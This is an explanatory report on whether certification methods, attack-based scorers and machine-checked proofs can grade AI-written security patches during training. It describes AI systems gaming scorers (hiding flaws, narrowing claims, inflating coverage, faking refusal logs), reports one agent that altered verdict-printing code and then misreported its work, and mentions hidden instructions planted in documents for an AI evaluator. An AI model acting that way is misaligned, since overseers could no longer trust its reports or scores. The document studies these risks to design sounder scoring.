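False rejections, like false acceptances, are hard to measure because someone has to establish independently whether the patch was sound. In the study by Iranmanesh and colleagues, reviewers rejected 26 finished patches from one model, GPT-5.6-luna. They used a fixed list of concerns, such as weakened security checks or deleted tests, and did not know which model had written a patch. Nobody can tell how many of those 26 rejections were wrong without examining the patches further.

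### Scoring a report that code has no flaw

AIxCC gave no points for reporting that a program was sound. In eight of the projects, the organisers had planted no flaws and hoped the systems would find real ones. A system that searched one of these projects thoroughly and correctly found nothing scored zero, the same as a system that had crashed. The organisers had little alternative, because they did not know whether those projects contained real flaws.

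The task of judging reports came closest to scoring a claim that a flaw is absent. Each of the 13 reports named a type of flaw and a place in the code. Eight were correct and five were not, so a system that rejected one of the five was in effect stating that the named flaw was absent from that place. The scoring was easy because the organisers knew the right answers.

The team 42-b3yond-6ug judged 10 of the 13 reports correctly and Shellphish 9, not much better than the 8 a system would have got by calling every report correct. Three other teams, including Team Atlanta, mainly compared each report with the attacks their systems had already found. This method can confirm a flaw but not rule one out, so these teams never marked a report as wrong. Team Atlanta confirmed two of the five false reports because it matched them to attacks on something else. Thirteen reports are too few to give a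 reliable error rate, but they show that systems that were good at attacking were not necessarily good at recognising false alarms.

False alarms are much easier to filter out when a system has to supply an attack. The organisers counted 55 attacks from Theori and could discard the 21 that did not work as soon as they had run them. All 43 from Team Atlanta worked.

By the same figures, Team Atlanta's winning system missed at least 20 of the 63 planted flaws. Its 43 working attacks were each on a different flaw, and some of those flaws may have been real rather than planted. No other team had more working attacks, so the other systems also missed at least 20 each. If the winning system had declared each project free of further flaws when it finished, many of those declarations would have been false. Some of the misses were due to breakdowns, though, and had little to do with how well the system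 could analyse code.

The experiment by Iranmanesh and colleagues allows a rough estimate of the error rate for a narrower kind of report. When their attacking agent failed to find a way around a patch, that amounted to a report that the patch was sound. Of the system's 98 final patches, 76 withstood all the hidden attacks and 22 did not. In at most four of those 22 cases, the agent ran out of rounds while its attacks were still succeeding. In the other 18 or more, it searched, found nothing, and missed an attack that a person had already written down. About one in five of its reports that a patch was sound was therefore wrong.

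This estimate comes from one small, inexpensive model, and a stronger one would probably miss less. But the agent had an easier job than an auditor of a whole program, because it knew what kind of flaw to look for and where the flaw had been. Some of the 76 patches that passed may also have gaps.

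## Whether certification methods can score an AI's security work

To train an AI system on security work, developers have it produce a batch of patches or reports, grade them with a scorer, and adjust the system so that outputs like the best ones become more likely. They repeat this cycle, so the scorer must be quick and cheap enough to grade thousands of outputs. It must also rank them, because the system learns only from differences between scores, and it must stay accurate while training pushes the system towards anything that raises its score.

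Certification is far too slow and expensive to score an AI's security work during training. Common Criteria evaluations take months to years and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. If a small training run needed 10,000 verdicts in 100 successive rounds, and each verdict took six months and cost $200,000, the run would take 50 years and cost $2 billion, even with each round's evaluations running in parallel.

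A certificate is also a poor way to rank outputs because it provides only one bit of information, certified or not. If two patches both pass, training gets no information about which is better. But one bit can be enough when verdicts are quick. A system that learns to prove theorems gets one bit per attempt, but it can make thousands of attempts, some of which fail.

The hardest requirement for a scoring method is to stay accurate when a system is optimized against it. A vendor submits a product once or a few times and learns little about what the laboratory misses. A system in training gets thousands of graded attempts, and training reinforces whatever fooled the scorer, even if nobody meant to fool it. A method that rarely misleads a certification laboratory could therefore mislead a training program often. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, ranks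 checks in eight tiers by how well they resist gaming. Formal proof checkers are at the top, human experts are in the sixth tier and a model's own judgment is at the bottom. A certificate depends heavily on expert judgment, but developers can use the examiners' methods without the certificate, and some of those methods are easy to automate.

### Claims, refusal tests and coverage

An AI system's security report can be graded if it includes a specific written claim. Nobody can refute a report that some code is merely "secure". But one counterexample would refute a report that no input under one megabyte makes version 2.1 write outside its own memory, and a user can see what that report leaves out.

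A system that writes its own claims can raise its score by claiming less. It could limit the claim to inputs under one kilobyte, or assume that another program has already checked the inputs. People do this too. *SoK* mentions consultants who aim for the smallest claim that a laboratory can evaluate. Certifiers sometimes object. The revision history of one published Security Target includes the entry "Expanded the TOE boundary to address certifier ORs", which means that the vendor enlarged the target of evaluation (TOE) in response to the certifiers' objections.

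A scorer can prevent the claim from being narrowed by fixing it in advance, as the US scheme does with exact conformance. But somebody then has to write a suitable claim for each kind of program, and flaws outside the claim don't lower the system's score.

Prescribed tests that check whether a device refuses bad input, such as a forged certificate, suit training better. A computer can run hundreds of them in minutes, and they catch obvious failures. The tests for US profiles are public, and *SoK* advises vendors to run them before the laboratory does. This is legitimate preparation for a vendor, but a system that trains on a fixed set of tests may learn to pass those tests and little else. A program that refused everything would also pass them all. The scorer therefore has to keep changing the forged inputs and mix in legitimate ones.

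Even then, the scorer may not know why the program refused. Patel suggested that devices log the reason for each refusal. But an AI system that writes both the check and the log message can learn to produce the message the scorer looks for, whatever the check did.

A program can calculate test coverage in seconds, so coverage can be used to rank outputs that all pass. In aviation, coverage targets also expose code that no requirements-based test reaches. But an AI system can raise its coverage even if its testing is no more thorough, for example by running every line without checking the results.

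An AI can also rearrange the code so that it needs fewer tests. The aviation rule required four tests for the decision to raise the ground spoilers if the pilot has armed them and either both legs carry weight or the wheels are spinning. If the program first stores the answer to "weight on both legs or wheels spinning" in a variable, then combines that variable with "armed", it behaves exactly as before, but three tests now satisfy the rule.

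| Test | Armed | Weight on both legs | Wheels spinning | Raise spoilers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | No |

One of the original four tests showed that spinning wheels alone raise the spoilers once the pilot has armed them, but none of the three does. A scorer that rewarded coverage and penalised running time would give the weaker tests a higher score.

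A better measure is to plant errors in the code and count how many the tests catch. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) reports such an experiment on a program that reads input for a proof checker. The program's tests, written by AI agents, missed 15 of 18 planted errors. Three of those 15 could have made the checker accept something false. It took 101 new tests to catch all 18. This count has the same limit as a count of flaws planted in a certified product.

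### An attack with a fixed budget

Evaluators attack a product for a limited time. A scorer could similarly have an AI attack each patch, with a limit of perhaps an hour and $10. A successful attack shows that the patch is flawed, but a failed attack is weaker evidence of a sound patch the more often the attacker misses flaws.

Suppose a system writes 1,000 patches and half are flawed. Each attack independently has a 60 percent chance of finding the flaw in a flawed patch, so three attacks all miss it with probability 0.4<sup>3</sup> = 0.064. The 500 sound patches survive all three attacks, and so do 32 of the flawed ones. Surviving the attacks therefore lowers the chance that a patch is flawed from 50 percent to 32 in 532, or about 6 percent.

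Now suppose that one flaw in five is of a kind this attacker never finds, but it still finds each of the others 60 percent of the time. All 100 patches with such a flaw survive, along with about 26 of the other 400 flawed ones. The chance that a surviving patch is flawed is 126 in 626, or 20 percent. Further attacks can eliminate the 26 but not the 100, so the chance never drops below 100 in 600, or about 17 percent.

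| Attacks survived | Chance of a flaw if the attacker can find every kind | Chance of a flaw if it never finds one in five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 29% | 34% |
| 2 | 14% | 25% |
| 3 | 6% | 20% |
| 5 | 1% | 17% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 17% |

A developer who looks only at the attack results can't tell which column applies, because the flaws that distinguish the columns never appear in those results. The first column also assumes that the attacks are independent, which is unlikely if the same model makes all of them. Notebookcheck describes a Linux flaw called Bad Epoll (CVE-2026-46242), which gives an ordinary user full control of the system. Anthropic's model Mythos had reviewed the section of code containing it and found a related flaw but missed this one, which a human researcher found.

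#### What training does to the numbers

Suppose an AI system writes 100 patches, of which 50 are sound, 40 have flaws the attacker can find and 10 have flaws it can't. After enough attacks, the scorer accepts 60 patches, 10 of them flawed. Training then changes how the system writes the other 40. If it learns to write all 40 without flaws, the scorer accepts all 100 patches, of which 10 are still flawed. If it writes 20 without flaws and gives the other 20 flaws the attacker can't find, the scorer again accepts all 100, but 30 are flawed.

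The score rises from 60 to 100 whether the AI learns to write sound code or to hide its flaws well. Which is more likely depends on which is easier to learn, and the score doesn't distinguish them. Training against fixed-budget attacks can still produce a much better system, because most ordinary mistakes are easier to fix than to hide. An attacker that took no part in the training needs to test the result.

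#### Why the verdict expires

A patch that survived an attacker one year may not survive a better attacker the next. Suppose the 626 surviving patches meet a new attacker that has a 60 percent chance of finding each flaw, whatever its kind. In a single round it would find flaws in about 76 of them, so roughly one verdict in eight would prove wrong even though nobody had changed the code. Attack potential has the same weakness, because help from an AI system reduces the time and expertise an attack needs.

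Alistair Woodman, a board member of the foundation that supports the Erlang programming language, wrote in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) that AI analysis of code went from "annoying AI-slop" in early 2025 to finding critical vulnerabilities in early 2026. This is one maintainer's impression, not a measurement. If he is roughly right, a verdict based on an AI attacker from early 2025 was of little use a year later.

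A scorer should store the attacker's version, budget and date with each verdict, much as a certificate names an exact product version. When a better attacker becomes available, the developer can use it to attack old outputs again, which is much cheaper than re-evaluating a certified product.

### Outside scorers and later penalties

In Gujarat, auditors reported far more honestly when the plants they audited no longer chose and paid them. This lesson applies only partly to AI training. A developer usually wants its own training scores to be accurate, because the scorer's mistakes end up in the product. An outside scorer is most useful when the developer publishes the score to attract customers or satisfy a regulator, since it then has a reason to prefer a high score to an accurate one.

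An outside scorer has the same blind spots whoever pays for it, and a system trained on its verdicts can learn them. Reserving the scorer for testing the finished system is safer, but this protection gradually weakens if the developer tests many versions and releases the one that scores best.

A developer could also assign outputs at random to several scorers. Suppose two attackers each miss one flaw in five, whatever their budget, and their misses are independent. Together they miss one flaw in 25, and the lowest possible chance of a remaining flaw falls from 17 percent to about 4 percent. If both miss the same flaws, it stays at 17 percent. Attackers built on similar models probably miss many of the same flaws. Certification laboratories seem to have done so too, since about 80 evaluations missed the leak in Infineon's signing code.

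Penalties for flaws found after certification rely on evidence that examiners didn't have at the time. Drimer and colleagues wanted certification authorities to be penalized for such flaws, and under the EUCC a vendor can lose its certificate. A company that expects a penalty has a reason to search harder before it declares a product sound.

Such a penalty is difficult to apply to an AI system. The leak in Infineon's chips went undiscovered for 14 years, by which time a developer would have replaced the system many times. Many flaws are never found. If only one false report in ten is exposed, the penalty has to be more than ten times the reward. Otherwise, a system that has found a flaw still gains on average by reporting that the code is clean. A penalty that large would also discourage the system from ever reporting that code is sound.

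A developer can avoid the delay by using flaws that have already surfaced. The developer gives the system an old version of a program, asks for a report, and compares the report with the flaws people found in later years. This gives immediate verdicts on real flaws. However, the system's training data may include the published fixes, and a flaw that nobody has found yet still counts as absent.

### Machine-checked proof and seL4

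A proof covers every permitted input, including those an attacker might not think to try. The seL4 kernel is the best-known example in operating systems. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, the C code of the kernel's verified configurations does exactly what the specification states, "and nothing more". For some configurations, further proofs show that the machine code matches the C code, and that the kernel stops one application from changing another's data, interfering with its resources or obtaining its secrets without permission.

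The original proof took about 20 person-years. The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof scripts have grown to roughly 200,000 lines, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code.

The foundation says nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since the proof was finished in 2009. It has an interest in that claim, but it also cites outside evidence about another verified program, the C compiler CompCert. Researchers tested CompCert for about six processor-years. The version under development in early 2011 was the only compiler they tested in which they found no case of a program being compiled wrongly.

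#### What the proofs leave out

seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what has to be true for the theorems to apply. The processor must work as the model predicts. About 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors, including the code that manages caches, must be correct, and so must about 1,200 lines of start-up code. Devices that can write directly to memory must not overwrite the kernel. The proof that secrets do not leak leaves out timing channels. Heiser (2026) adds that the verification currently covers only configurations that use a single processor core.

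Some of these assumptions turned out to be false. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (July 2026) describes a critical flaw on 32-bit Arm processors. A program with enough authority could crash the whole system by asking the kernel to do cache maintenance on memory that was no longer mapped. Every earlier version had the flaw, including verified configurations, whose proofs assume that cache maintenance works. The same release fixed a less serious flaw in how the kernel switches between programs, which the proofs also assume to be correct. A third flaw let an attacker run code inside the kernel, but only in an unverified configuration for Intel-type processors.

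By the rule from the keypad lock, none of the three contradicts the theorems, but a customer's system would still have crashed. For Windows 2000, Microsoft assumed a benign environment, which no review of its code could establish. The seL4 developers instead mostly assume that particular pieces of code and hardware work, so reviewers know where to look.

The seL4 developers have since audited the code that the proofs don't cover in verified configurations, and they did so before their next release, 17.0.0. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, they thank Anthropic for reporting some of the flaws that the release fixed, but they don't explain how Anthropic found them.

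### Proofs written by AI systems

Proof is attractive for training because the checker is quick and rejects wrong arguments, however persuasive they sound. Until recently, AI systems could not write proofs about real software. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, trained a small model that proved 51.67 percent of 660 existing theorems from the seL4 project. The best earlier result was 27.06 percent, on a different set of 340 theorems. The researchers gave the model the relevant definitions and earlier theorems, so it did not have to work out which intermediate results it needed. In March, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) presented a typical seL4 theorem that two other models failed to prove after about a minute of reasoning.

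Larger efforts with newer systems had more success. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes using Anthropic's Opus 4.6 to write a 7,800-line correctness proof for a compiler in about 96 hours. Its author had previously spent several months writing a comparable proof by hand.

Deciding what to prove is now often harder than proving it. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes AI agents that helped verify xv6, a small operating system. Several times an agent could not finish a large change, and the researchers had to discard its work and restart with a more precise goal. Three parts took three tries each. In one, which concerned files surviving a restart, the agents first chose properties that were strong enough to show that the kernel was safe but did not connect the blocks on the disk to files and directories.

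*Pre-QED* (2026) argues that the bottleneck has moved from finding proofs to deciding what to prove. Its approach is to prove that a small program that calls a library can never reach an error. An AI agent first reads the library's code and documentation and works out a contract stating the order in which a program may call the functions and the values it may pass. If the contract forbids long inputs, an overflow caused by a long input becomes impossible by definition. A scorer that let the AI system write its own contract would therefore have the same problem as it has with written claims.

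#### Checking that the answer is "no"

Many tools for verifying software rely on a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a list of conditions. If the conditions describe a way for the code to break its specification, a solution is a flaw that anyone can check. If the solver reports that there is no solution, there is nothing comparable to check. The same asymmetry exists between attacks and secure products, but here the solver can remedy it by outputting a proof that no solution exists.

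For example, take two values *x* and *y*, each true or false, and four conditions:

1. *x* is true or *y* is true.
2. *x* is true or *y* is false.
3. *x* is false or *y* is true.
4. *x* is false or *y* is false.

If *x* were false, condition 1 would require *y* to be true and condition 2 would require it to be false, so *x* must be true. But then condition 3 requires *y* to be true and condition 4 requires it to be false, so there is no solution. A small program can check these steps without searching. Real proofs of this kind can run to gigabytes, but each step is just as simple.

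Philipp had AI agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, build checkers for such proofs and then prove the checkers correct. A person reviewed the specifications, but nobody reviewed the code or the proofs. The new checkers confirmed the solver's "no" in all 3,726 cases where a verification tool had relied on one. The cases came from Philipp's own example programs and from the checkers themselves, so they do not show how well the method works on other people's code.

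The project also found errors in existing tools. Three proof checkers accepted false proofs, and four solvers reported no solution when one existed. Another solver parsed its input incorrectly and produced a valid proof about a different problem. An AI that came across such an error during training would get full marks for a false claim, and training would reinforce the behavior that produced it.

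Philipp then tested the defences by planting defects. The verified checkers rejected every false proof, but the ordinary software that enforced the project's rules had six gaps. For example, it accepted tests that checked nothing and some changes to specifications that were supposed to be frozen. Philipp closed the gaps and repeated the planted-defect tests successfully, but cautions that new variants might still get through. In an earlier trial, an AI agent had altered the code that prints the verdict and then reported that it had created nothing.

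Some backdoors would not invalidate any proof. The specification required only that the checker never accept a false proof, so a checker that also secretly sent a copy of its input elsewhere would satisfy it. Only a person reading the specification could notice that it didn't forbid this. Scoring patches has the same limit, because a scorer can demand proof only of properties that somebody has written down, and most programs have no formal specification.

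### Proposals and trials in certification

NIST has a project to automate parts of FIPS 140 validation, which NIST (2025) called "heavily manual" and too slow to keep up with industry. Laboratories would submit test evidence as structured data in a standard format, which would reduce manual review. NIST (2026) published a guide to the project in April and asked for comments by 1 June. So far, the main alternative to automation has been less rigorous review. NIST's interim certificates were valid for only two years for this reason, according to *The NCCoE's Automation of the CMVP* (2024), a blog post by the testing laboratory atsec.

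Automated submissions would shorten the wait for a certificate but would not make the examination deeper. Part of the certification work would suit AI training, because a scorer can run known-answer tests on AI-written encryption code within seconds. But those tests would have missed most of the flaws in OpenSSL's module.

There seems to be no published trial of an AI system as an evaluator under FIPS 140 or the Common Criteria. The discussion of AI in *SoK* is about how to evaluate products that contain it. An AI evaluator could sensibly start by reading documents. Cohney and colleagues found fixed keys by reading the policies of 288 vendors, and an AI system could check every new policy against a list of such weaknesses. Human evaluators could then spend more of their time attacking the product. But vendors would soon learn what the system looks for, and a vendor could hide instructions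 to it in a document.

#### Formal proof in European rules

Advocates of formal proof want certification rules to give it more credit. June Andronick, who heads both the seL4 Foundation and a company that sells verification, proposed three additions to a draft European standard for operating systems under the Cyber Resilience Act. The additions name formal verification as a way to establish that a system works correctly, protects data from changes and keeps it confidential. She reports in her abstract for the seL4 Foundation's 2026 conference that the standard's drafters accepted all three, although the standard was not yet final. She argues that without them, the maker of a verified system would still have to produce weaker evidence, such as a scan for memory errors.

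Andronick's company would gain from such a rule, but she is right that a proof covering every memory access is better evidence than a scan of the same code. The case for making proof compulsory is weaker. The organisers of a panel at the same conference acknowledged that regulators have legitimate concerns, because there are not yet enough tools, training and qualified people. They also described a deadlock in which nobody invests in proof until there is a market, and there is no market until authorities require proof. Anjana Rajan, a former White House cyber official, raised the more basic objection that each component can behave exactly as proven while the whole system remains unpredictable.

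#### Assurance levels for AI audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" for outside audits of leading AI companies. An audit at the first level takes a few weeks and relies mostly on API access to the company's models. The second takes months or longer and adds partial access to the systems' internals, internal documents and staff interviews. At the third, auditors stay for years, have full access and may examine any area of concern.

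The levels describe how confident the auditors can be in their conclusion, so Shapiro's complaint about EAL4 applies here too. A high level means little to a reader who doesn't know what the company claimed. An advocate of these audits could answer that they also cover how the company works, which a single product evaluation mostly does not.

Even the lowest certification level is far too slow to score individual patches, but auditors could examine the scorer instead. They could plant flaws in its test cases and count how many it catches, or attack a sample of the patches it accepted with a tool that wasn't used in training. Auditors at the second level would also see samples of the training logs, and could check whether the system's claims narrowed as its score rose.
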